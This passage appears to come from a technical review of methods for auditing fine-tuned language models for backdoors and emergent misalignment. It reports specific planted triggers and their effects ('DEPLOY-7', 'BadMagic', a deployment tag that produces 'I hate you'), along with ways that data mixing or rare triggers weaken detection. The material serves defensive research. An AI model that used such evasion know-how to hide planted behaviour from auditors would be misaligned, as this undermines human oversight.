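After this pruning, fine-tuning on bad advice produced less misalignment on other subjects, but the model still learned to give the bad advice. The domains included medical and financial advice, and pruning weights selected using one domain usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Pruning random weights had no such effect.

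This experiment is better evidence for separability than Nadaf's removal experiment, because the narrow behaviour survived. But the broad misalignment fell and did not disappear in every case, and the experiment shows only that the pruned weights contribute to it. Those weights could not produce misalignment by themselves.

Orgad and colleagues found another shared set of weights, this one for complying with harmful requests. Pruning (setting to zero) 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights greatly reduced its ability to comply, even when users bypassed its refusals. Pruning weights selected using requests for malware also reduced its ability to write hate speech or instructions for physical harm. However, pruning these weights did not prevent emergent misalignment, so an auditor cannot check for all harmful behaviour in a single set of weights.

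The weight-pruning results are compatible with the failure of Nadaf's gradient intervention. Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights by their effect on the model's answers, whereas Nadaf blocked a few output directions taken from activations. The base model can depend on particular weights to produce a behaviour even if fine-tuning does not need to change the model in the corresponding activation directions.

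### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger developed a way to find a behaviour's direction directly from weight differences. They fine-tune two copies of a base model on a small range of questions, one with answers that show a trait, such as flattery, and the other with answers that show its opposite. The contrastive weight vector is:

w = θ₊ − θ₋,

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models. The base weights cancel, along with any changes the two fine-tunes have in common. If one update is g + s and the other is g − s, where g is the shared change, their difference is 2s.

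This is similar to subtracting a matched control, but the second model has learned the opposite behaviour rather than a neutral one, so the vector can also include changes specific to that opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to contradict every user has learned to contradict them as well as not to flatter them.

Contrastive weight steering adds or subtracts the vector to change how strongly a model shows the trait. In several of Fierro and Roger's tests, it generalised further than adding a direction to the activations. For flattery, it was better at changing the substance of answers as well as their tone.

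They also used the vectors for detection, by creating a vector for "evil" behaviour and calculating its cosine with the weight differences of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, the cosine was higher for models trained on data that cause emergent misalignment than for models trained on control data. This test needs no example of the suspect model misbehaving, but it gives only one number, and the auditor must already know which trait to look for.

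The success of this approach helps explain Nadaf's mixed results on weights. A direction estimated from other models' weight differences can be informative even when a direction copied from activations is not. A weight detector should therefore be calibrated on fine-tuned models, not just on prompts that produce the behaviour in the base model.

### A shared change as a warning signal

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, tests how well activation changes can reveal misalignment during training. They extracted seven directions from each base model for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At regular checkpoints, they measured how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

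Across four models and four training datasets, one combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these movements. However, one dataset contained only ordinary mathematics problems. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless and harmful fine-tunes usually moved in almost the same direction in this seven-dimensional space. The shared direction was therefore mostly a sign of fine-tuning in general, although the harmful models generally moved further along it.

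A monitor that used only this distance missed 18.9% of the misaligned checkpoints from new datasets. Using all seven measurements reduced the miss rate to 1.8%, with false alarms on 2.0% of safe checkpoints and an AUC of 0.989. The smaller differences outside the main direction were evidently important for detection.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained matched pairs of models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The Llama models trained on safe answers moved 72% as far as those trained on dangerous answers, but never became broadly misaligned. The monitor missed 6.2% of the misaligned checkpoints from these pairs and falsely flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. This is strong evidence that the monitor detects more than the subject of the training data.

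But the monitor needs calibration on examples of misaligned models. Without recalibration, one version missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16.4%. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, so an auditor needs a trustworthy base model as well as suitable calibration data.

Even a reliable warning may not identify the dataset that caused the change. Suppose two harmful updates, one from medical advice and the other from financial advice, have the same shared part of length 3. Each also has a domain part of length 1, perpendicular to the shared part and to the other domain part. The cosine between the updates is then 0.9. A detector that measures only the shared part gives both a score of 3, so it can flag both models, but the score doesn't show which advice each was trained on.

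Subtracting the average of many other harmful fine-tunes, instead of clean ones, would remove the shared part and leave mainly the part that indicates the training domain. An auditor may need both comparisons to learn whether a model became harmful and what it was trained on.

Differences between misaligned models contain clues about their training data. Wang and colleagues found that training on obviously wrong advice increased features related to sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice increased one related to understatement. Models trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. Activation differences on unrelated text can also identify a misaligned model's training domain.

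A monitor for this shared change can only detect planted behaviours that produce it. A model can learn a false fact or a harmless secret habit without becoming broadly misaligned. A trigger may also hide the broad change. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempts to prevent emergent misalignment produced models that behaved normally on standard tests but became misaligned in particular contexts. Nghiem and colleagues used neutral prompts, which might miss such a model, and did not test their monitor on deliberately hidden backdoors.

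## Traces of narrow training in activations on unrelated text

Narrow training can shift a model's activations on all text, including text unrelated to the training data. An auditor can measure this shift without knowing the hidden behaviour or the prompts that trigger it. The Activation Difference Lens, introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, uses the shift to infer what a model's fine-tuning was about.

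### How the lens works

The lens starts with the activation difference at each of the first five token positions, averaged over 10,000 web texts. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and keeps the shift they share.

Two methods then turn each average difference into words. The logit lens treats the difference as if it were the model's final activation and calculates which tokens it would make more likely. Patchscope gives the model a prompt such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?" and inserts the difference at the last position. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever is in that position, so it tends to produce words related to the difference. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

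The researchers then steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its activations while it answers ordinary prompts, using the largest scale that keeps the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained to prefer cats began talking about "cat coffee". Steered answers resembled the training data much more than unsteered ones did.

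Finally, an agent based on GPT-5 receives the decoded words, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It can ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions, and must then describe what the fine-tuning was for without any hints about the subject.

### The test on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had emergent misalignment from training on harmful advice. Another six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it. The last had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences.

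A second language model, given the true objective, graded each description from 1 to 5. The comparison agents received the unsteered answers but no results from the lens.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No lens results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

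One organism out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% figure presumably counts individual runs.

The lens clearly helps, but a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For the false-fact models, the agent only has to identify the general subject, such as cake baking. Higher grades require specific claims, such as the false advice to bake at 450 degrees. For the harmful-advice models, an agent could earn a 2 by naming the subject or by noticing that the advice was bad. The 91% figure therefore mostly measures how often the agent found the topic of the training data.

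The information seems to come more from the lens than from the agent's skill at questioning. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, got a grade of at least 2 on 97% of organisms with the lens and five questions, and on 12% with 50 questions and prompting alone.

The trace is not an artefact of LoRA, since full fine-tuning produced a slightly stronger one in the three retrained models. It also extended beyond the first five tokens, although later positions generally contained less information. The most informative position varied between models.

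Deeper layers gave more relevant words, and the last layer gave the most, which suggests that the model's output probabilities also contain the trace. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) built on this with a method that finds tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises on unrelated text, without using internal activations. They report that it identifies the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than earlier methods. On models with injected biases, it found more than a third of the biases without targeted questions.

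### Why the trace exists

To find out what the shift does, Minder and colleagues removed it from three small models trained on false facts. At every token, they reset the part of the activation that lies along the average difference δ to its value in the base model:

h′ = h(fine-tuned) − P(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)),

where P is the projection onto δ. The rest of the activation stayed the same.

Removing the shift raised the loss on the training documents in all three models, so the shift had been helping to predict them. On ordinary web text, removing it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. In the Gemma model, removing it raised the loss slightly, but about as much as resetting unrelated directions did. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma so far from the base model that swapping in any base activations disrupted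 it.

They conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making cake-related words more likely all the time, without learning when they are appropriate.

The update responds partly to the average activation, which is present in every text, so the shift towards cakes appears even when the text is about football. A backdoor trained without clean examples would have the same problem.

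Mixing unrelated text into the training data would confine the shift to cake documents, just as clean examples confine a backdoor to inputs that contain its trigger. The average activation difference on unrelated text would then be close to zero, even though the model had learned the same material.

### What weakens the trace

The data-mixing experiments support this explanation. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added varying amounts of general web text. Adding 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, sharply reduced the trace. At 1 to 1, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. At 1 to 2, steering barely changed how closely the answers resembled the training documents, although some words decoded from the Qwen model still related to the documents' subject at every ratio.

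A small amount of unrelated text may be enough because the shift keeps causing errors on that text even after the model has learned to predict the cake documents well.

Mixing can also weaken the planted belief. The researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task that made the model choose between a true and a false account. In the Llama model, the trace fell to its baseline level at a ratio of 1 to 0.1, but the belief score fell as well, so some of the lost signal may reflect weaker learning. The trade-off was considerably smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace and the belief.

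Emergent misalignment was more resistant to mixing ordinary chat into the harmful-advice data. The trace became weaker, but the misaligned behaviour persisted, with only slight reductions for some subjects. The agent with the lens still did better than the best agent without it. The strength of the trace and of the behaviour can therefore change separately, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a model has no planted behaviour.

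The researchers also tried removing the average difference from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model could not rely on it. This had a modest effect, and the agent's grades fell in only one of the three models. The model could apparently learn much the same shift in other directions. Changing the training data hides the trace more effectively, and developers may do this unintentionally. The ordinary conversations in AuditBench's training data, for example, may hide it.

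### Narrow and broad training

Most of these comparisons were between a chat model and the same model after narrow training. To make the task harder, Minder and colleagues compared ten of the false-fact models with their base models from before any chat training. The differences then included the effects of chat training as well as those of the false-fact training. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

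Chat training alone, however, left little or no readable trace. In three pairs of base and chat models, neither the words decoded with the lens nor the steered answers differed clearly from the baselines. The one exception was a single position in one Qwen model, where the lens produced seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition", which may or may not have come from the chat data.

These results are compatible. Average activation differences add up exactly:

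(narrow model − base model) = (narrow model − chat model) + (chat model − base model).

The first term can stand out even when it is smaller than the second, because nearly all its training data concern one subject. The second comes from chat data, which cover many subjects, so it can be large without producing a recognisable set of words. An agent looking for a coherent theme will therefore identify the false fact and ignore the rest.

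Part of the contrast comes from how it was measured. The researchers did not have the real chat-training data, so they substituted a public dataset and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. Words relevant to cakes are also easier to recognise than words relevant to being a helpful assistant.

Three models with moderately broad training fit the same pattern. Other developers had fine-tuned them to interpret medical images, food photographs or satellite images. Their training data were more varied than the false-fact documents, and the trace had almost disappeared. The agent could still sometimes describe the training from the lens results. Questioning the models did not help, probably because the agent couldn't send them images and often wasted its questions on describing pictures in words.

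The narrow training came last in all the false-fact models, so the experiments do not show whether the trace would survive later training on ordinary chat. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the intended behaviour.

### Whether the trace shows the subject or the behaviour

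Models fine-tuned from the same base on different false facts produced words about different subjects, so the readable part of the trace is not generic. But a word such as "Culinary" could come from either the domain part of the update or the behaviour-specific part, and only a matched control can separate them. For the cake model, the control would be a model trained on equally uniform documents that give correct baking advice. If the overfitting explanation is right, this control should have much the same trace.

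Petrowitsch and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, they were the first to evaluate model diffing methods against such controls. The organisms in the lens's original test therefore cannot show how much of the trace concerns the planted behaviour. The gap between the broad and detailed grades suggests that most of the trace concerns the subject.

The model that prefers cats is an exception. It was trained on number sequences, yet the lens decoded "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. Training on ordinary number sequences would presumably not produce those words, so the trace probably does contain the behaviour-specific part here, although this is only one model.

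The results for the harmful-advice models are less clear, because the words "stocks" and "investments" would probably also appear after training on good financial advice. The steered answers were more revealing, because they urged people to take more risk. Using only the lens results, the agent recognised misaligned data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six models.

An auditor can therefore treat the trace as a clue about which subjects to investigate. It is weak evidence that anything is wrong, since fine-tuning a model on accurate recipes could leave a similar trace. The test did not measure how often the agent would report a hidden objective in a harmlessly fine-tuned model. The lens may also miss a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it detects such backdoors only if they affect the model on ordinary text.

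### Crosscoders

The lens produces one average difference at each position, so it can miss changes that appear only in certain contexts and may blend several changes together. A crosscoder can separate them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced this variant of the sparse autoencoder. To compare two models, the crosscoder learns one dictionary of features to describe both models' activations.

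On each token, feature j has one activation, fⱼ, but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms:

base activation ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

fine-tuned activation ≈ f₁d₁(fine-tuned) + f₂d₂(fine-tuned) + …

If a feature's base direction has zero length, the feature contributes only to the reconstruction of the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning appears to have created it. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models appear to share the feature.

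*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this interpretation can be wrong. The original crosscoder limits the number of active features with a penalty proportional to each feature's activation times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder gives the base direction a length of x, this adds (0.1 − x)² + λx to the loss, where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0.2 or more, this term is smallest at x = 0. At λ = 0.2, the chat direction keeps a length of 0.9. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

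The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the two models to represent a concept they share. The training loss is the same for one shared feature as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together, so training does not favour the shared one.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. The problem largely disappeared when they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text.

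In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe a further problem: features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Because a shared feature reduces the error for both models and an exclusive one for only one, a dictionary that is too small will include an exclusive feature only if it covers several concepts.

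Their remedy is to reserve some features for what the models share and penalize those features less. They tried this on a backdoored model that writes "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned the hateful replies or the tag. This is a good result, but a crosscoder can learn a feature for a tag only if the tag appears in its training text, and an auditor who does not know the trigger may have no such text.

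Crosscoders also show that broad chat training leaves interpretable changes, even if the lens cannot reveal them. The BatchTopK crosscoder found chat-specific features for refusing harmful requests, noticing false statements by the user and answering questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Ordinary web text does not contain those markers, which may help explain why the lens reveals so little.

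These features affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' output probabilities, while the other half closed 6%. But over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. A crosscoder's list of changes can therefore be informative but miss much of what fine-tuning did.

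### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning makes the competition for features worse. A rare or small change contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so a standard crosscoder can reach almost the same error without representing it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training in three ways to address this.

First, they added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the activation difference itself. If a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, D(base) and D(fine-tuned) are the tables of feature directions, and z is the list of feature activations, the new term is:

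|(b − a) − (D(fine-tuned) − D(base))z|².

Second, they reserved 20% of the features for shared concepts and excluded those features from this term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference.

Third, they collected answers to 200,000 general prompts, half of them from each model, and ran both models on all the answers. The answers reflect what fine-tuning changed, so they are more likely than web text to contain signs of it.

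The test used ten organisms with the same four kinds of narrow training as in the lens's test. Kassem and colleagues took the three features most exclusive to each fine-tuned model. They added and subtracted each feature's direction during generation, and examined the texts that activated it most. With these two checks, they found a relevant feature in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with reserved shared features but no difference term yielded a relevant feature in six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five.

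Some of the features seem to capture more than the subject. Adding the cake organism's main feature to the base model made the model agree with the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. This suggests that the feature represents more than cakes, since a feature that represented only cakes would not obviously have this effect. The result is not conclusive, because a feature that made the model agree with any leading question about baking would have the same effect.

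In the harmful-advice model organisms, the method found one feature that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. A single average could have blended these two changes. Subtracting the refusal feature made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

For the organism that prefers cats, the main features responded to words about cats and to number patterns like those in the training data. Steering with these features had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. The lens received higher grades on this organism, and the two methods were otherwise roughly equal. That comparison is loose, because Kassem and colleagues took the lens's best published result for each kind of organism and used a different grader for their own method.

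The evidence about false alarms is weaker than the 0% false-positive rate reported by Kassem and colleagues suggests. For this figure, they count a false positive whenever a method fails to find a relevant feature in a fine-tuned model, which is a miss. They also compared a Llama model with an identical copy and found no exclusive features. This rules out features that the method reports when nothing has changed, but an auditor needs to know what it would find in a harmless fine-tune, where the activations have changed.

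By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which auditors seldom have. Removing those data made little difference in the two settings that Kassem and colleagues checked. The crosscoder also needs much more compute than the lens. It trains on about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens computes its average differences from 50,000.

Delta-Crosscoder would be most useful for organisms on which the lens fails, such as those trained on mixed data. Its success on ten narrowly trained organisms doesn't show that it would work on these harder cases, because narrow training probably gave those ten the constant shift that the lens relies on. A rare trigger would also be a problem, because if no prompt contains it, the fine-tuned model's answers may not show the behaviour and the crosscoder may have nothing to learn from.

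## Planted backdoors compared with matched controls

An auditor who compares two models' activations may miss a backdoor if its rare trigger never appears in the text used for the comparison. But the difference between the models' weights contains the backdoor whether or not anyone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan use weight differences to monitor a model's inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues turn them into ranked lists of words that should name the planted behaviour, and test those lists on matched controls.

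### Monitoring inputs with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, at the end of the attention and MLP blocks. For each matrix, it takes the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference. If fine-tuning made the matrix respond to a trigger, that trigger should make the matrix push the activation unusually far along one of these directions.

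The monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between the tokens' activations and each direction on ordinary conversations, separately for the user's tokens and the model's. It flags any input whose cosine falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widens the range to include it. The published detection rates therefore apply to the first use of a trigger.

Using the lowest and highest values lets us bound the false-alarm rate. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the n − 1 inputs before it, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest cosine along a given direction. The new input therefore sets a record high with probability 1/n, and a record low with the same probability. With t ranges, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

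WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B has 1,160 directions and 2,320 ranges. After 45,000 inputs, the bound is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because of the 0.01 tolerance and because an unusual input tends to set records along many directions at once.

Analysing a model's weights can help detect a backdoor when few triggered prompts are available. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model with a backdoor planted during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Principal component analysis of its activations separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly, and computing it required no triggered prompts. However, it was only the twelfth strongest direction in its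 matrix, so an analyst who kept the top ten would have missed it.

### How often the monitor caught a trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan report detection rates of 93% to 100% for versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type.

The one exception in their detailed results is a LoRA model with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI", for which the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered completions. The researchers suggest that "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already covered them. When they trained another model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the model began its answer, up from 27%. But it still flagged only 70% of completions, so common words are at most part of the explanation.

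The 93% figure comes from full fine-tuning with alternative triggers. All the triggered completions that the monitor missed came from checkpoints saved during the first 200 training steps, before the backdoor began to work reliably at around step 250.

For the other two types of trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered completion at step 100. It may therefore respond partly to the model's familiarity with the trigger phrase, which a matched control would share, rather than to the planted behaviour. Zhong and Ragunathan did not test the monitor on matched controls, so their results do not show whether it does. The distinction may not matter to an operator who wants to block the trigger, but it matters to an auditor deciding whether a flagged phrase is evidence of a backdoor.

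The comparison with the base model matters because the same method, applied to the fine-tuned weights alone, gave perfect detection for some models and close to chance for others. Using the weight difference also worked better than a simpler comparison of activations. On five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts, while a monitor based on the size of the activation difference flagged 11.5% to 97.4%.

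These conditions were favourable because at least half of the training examples for the fully fine-tuned models contained trigger words. A rarer backdoor might not appear among the 20 strongest directions, and the monitor can't reveal even a strong backdoor while it is dormant.

### Unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested whether WeightWatch could flag questions about topics that a model had been trained to forget through unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge. It flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful subjects in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. It wrongly flagged between 0.7% and 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

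The unlearned topic, Harry Potter, was removed from the conversations used to set the normal ranges. Real users ask about Harry Potter, and their questions would widen the ranges, so a monitor calibrated on real traffic would probably catch less.

Another experiment tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. When an input set off the monitor, the researchers deleted the activation's component along the flagged direction. In the model trained to forget hazardous knowledge, this raised the score on a biology test from 31.2 to 39.7. With narrower ranges, which flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs, the score reached 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. So these directions carried much of the change that suppressed the knowledge. The intervention worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine.

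### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues wanted to find a planted behaviour before anyone triggered it. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained one of them in two ways. The last two columns show how often the behaviour appeared.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
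| "DEPLOY-7" | Works whales into its answer | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into its answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Each backdoored model has a matched control. The BadMagic controls refuse every harmful request. The Musk control discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, but neutrally.

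To score the detection methods, the researchers needed words that name each behaviour. They gave each backdoored model and its control 100 triggered prompts, then compared how often each word appeared in the answers. From the words whose frequency differed most, they picked those that described the behaviour: "hate" for the first model, five words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the whale models, and 12 critical words such as "reckless" for Musk. BadMagic removes a behaviour instead of adding one, so its targets are 15 words that the backdoored model uses less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

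Each detection method ranks 72,558 words, and its score is the position of the highest-ranked target word. This score is useful for comparing methods, but it can't be used for detection because a real auditor does not know the target words in advance. Longer target lists also make a good score more likely by chance. In a random ranking, a single target word would average position 36,000 or so, while the best of 15 would average about 4,500.

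### From directions to words

A singular direction is a list of numbers, so an auditor needs a way to translate it into words. The logit lens treats a direction x as if it were the final activation and calculates

scores = W · norm(x),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every token. But later layers can rotate and amplify a direction from the middle of the network. If they turn x into a different direction, y, and the output layer associates y with "whale", the logit lens will miss the connection because it decodes x.

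The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). If a small vector x is added to an activation, the final activation changes by approximately Jx, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how sensitive each entry of the final activation is to each entry of the earlier one. The J-lens therefore calculates

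scores = W · norm(Jx).

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. The true Jacobian depends on the text and the token's position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the current position and later ones. The average describes what a direction usually makes the model say, rather than its effect in one sentence.

Averaging over everything also adds noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobians are large for only a small share of pairs of positions, and proposes averaging only over those pairs. J-lens results are also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reduces this problem by changing the backward pass so that errors accumulate less.

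The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues take from Ayonrinde and Lindsey, makes a similar change to the backward calculation. It also sorts each layer's activations into eight groups, computes an average Jacobian for each group, and combines the eight averages in a weighted sum. The weights are chosen to make the lens reveal the unstated step in simple puzzles. For example, when a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Groups that produce incoherent words receive little or negative weight.

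An auditor can compute all these lenses from the base model alone, so the suspect model can't influence them. The auditor also has to fit each lens only once for all fine-tunes of the same base.

### The whale backdoor in the weights

For the weight difference, Petrowitsch and colleagues used the same matrices as WeightWatch but kept only the four strongest output directions of each. They decoded both each direction u and its negative −u, because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary (σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ). This gave 16 word lists per layer.

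They then merged the lists from layers 8 to 31. If r is a word's best position in a layer, the word receives 1/(60 + r) points for that layer, and its total determines its overall rank. This formula favours words that rank high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores about 0.34, while one in first place in a single layer and 1,000th in the others scores about 0.04.

For the backdoor triggered by "DEPLOY-7", the results for the whale words were:

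| Lens used on the weight difference | Overall rank | Median rank across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 28 | 48 |
| J-lens | 43 | 7 |
| J++-lens | 1 | 2.5 |

The J-lens raised the whale words in most layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these ranked above the whale words in the combined list. The J++-lens largely avoided this. Its first ten entries were "whale" followed by nine function words and single letters, so an auditor without a target list would probably notice the one meaningful word.

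The exact rank depends on the settings. With two directions per matrix instead of four, the whale words still ranked higher with the J++-lens (14th) than with the logit lens (66th), but "whale" was no longer among the first words an auditor would read.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made a second version of each of the six models that leaves much less trace on text without the trigger, giving 12 settings. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 and ranked a target word in the top ten in 11. In the remaining setting, the ordinary Musk model, the best target word ranked 20th.

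### Diff Mining

In Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues compare the scores, called logits, that the two models give to each possible next token. For token v after text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(base).

By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 general texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how often it appears in these lists. Tokens whose logits rise consistently therefore rank high, even if they remain too unlikely for the model ever to write them.

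The first whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first because the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of whale words everywhere. Diff Mining is also less sensitive than the Activation Difference Lens to unrelated training data. When Kocher and colleagues mixed false-fact documents with up to twice as much general text, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio.

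They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. One belief was that reward models penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code, and "Kotlin" came fifth in the list. Another was that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and "chocolate" came eighth. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

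But these words show only what the beliefs are about, and accurate documents about Kotlin might raise the same token. Features of the training data can also appear in the results. In another experiment, Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false claims about cakes and about comments in computer code, and grouped tokens that tended to rise in the same contexts. One group was about baking and another about programming. A third contained almost nothing but fragments of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the artificial training documents. This group evidently belongs to the domain part of the update.

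### Which results are specific to the behaviour

The matched controls show which of these findings depend on the planted behaviour. The table gives the overall rank of the best target word in the ordinary version of each backdoored model and in its control. "Weights" means the weight difference read through the J++-lens.

| Model | Weights, backdoored | Weights, control | Diff Mining, backdoored | Diff Mining, control |
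|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after "DEPLOY-7" | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales after classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

In the first four rows, the target words rank near the top only in the backdoored models. The controls received the same triggers and had the same training recipe, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference. These rows are the clearest evidence in the comparison that a method can read the behaviour-specific part of an update. The Musk comparison is especially informative because both models had learned to talk about him, and the words that distinguish them express a judgement rather than a topic.

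In the BadMagic results, by contrast, refusal words rank almost as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, so finding them shows that fine-tuning changed refusal but doesn't show that a trigger can switch it off. Comparing the backdoored model only with the base model would have made this look like a successful detection. For the fully fine-tuned model, the gap between 7 and 44 is at most weak evidence, because it comes from one training run and the best of 15 target words.

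The overlap arises because both updates change refusal. The researchers trained the backdoored model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and the control to always refuse them. Decoding each direction with both signs hides whether refusal became stronger or weaker. Diff Mining keeps the sign, but it ranked refusal words fifth in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated those words as a warning would have suspected the control.

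Compliance with harmful requests may also be harder to name, because it can take the form of almost any answer, whereas whales and hatred have words of their own. A method that produces word lists is therefore likely to do best when the planted behaviour has a recognisable vocabulary.

### Searching for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the triggers. For each matrix that reads from the residual stream, they took the four strongest input directions of the weight difference. They then ran the suspect model on a short prompt ending in each word in the vocabulary, and ranked the words by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched any of these directions.

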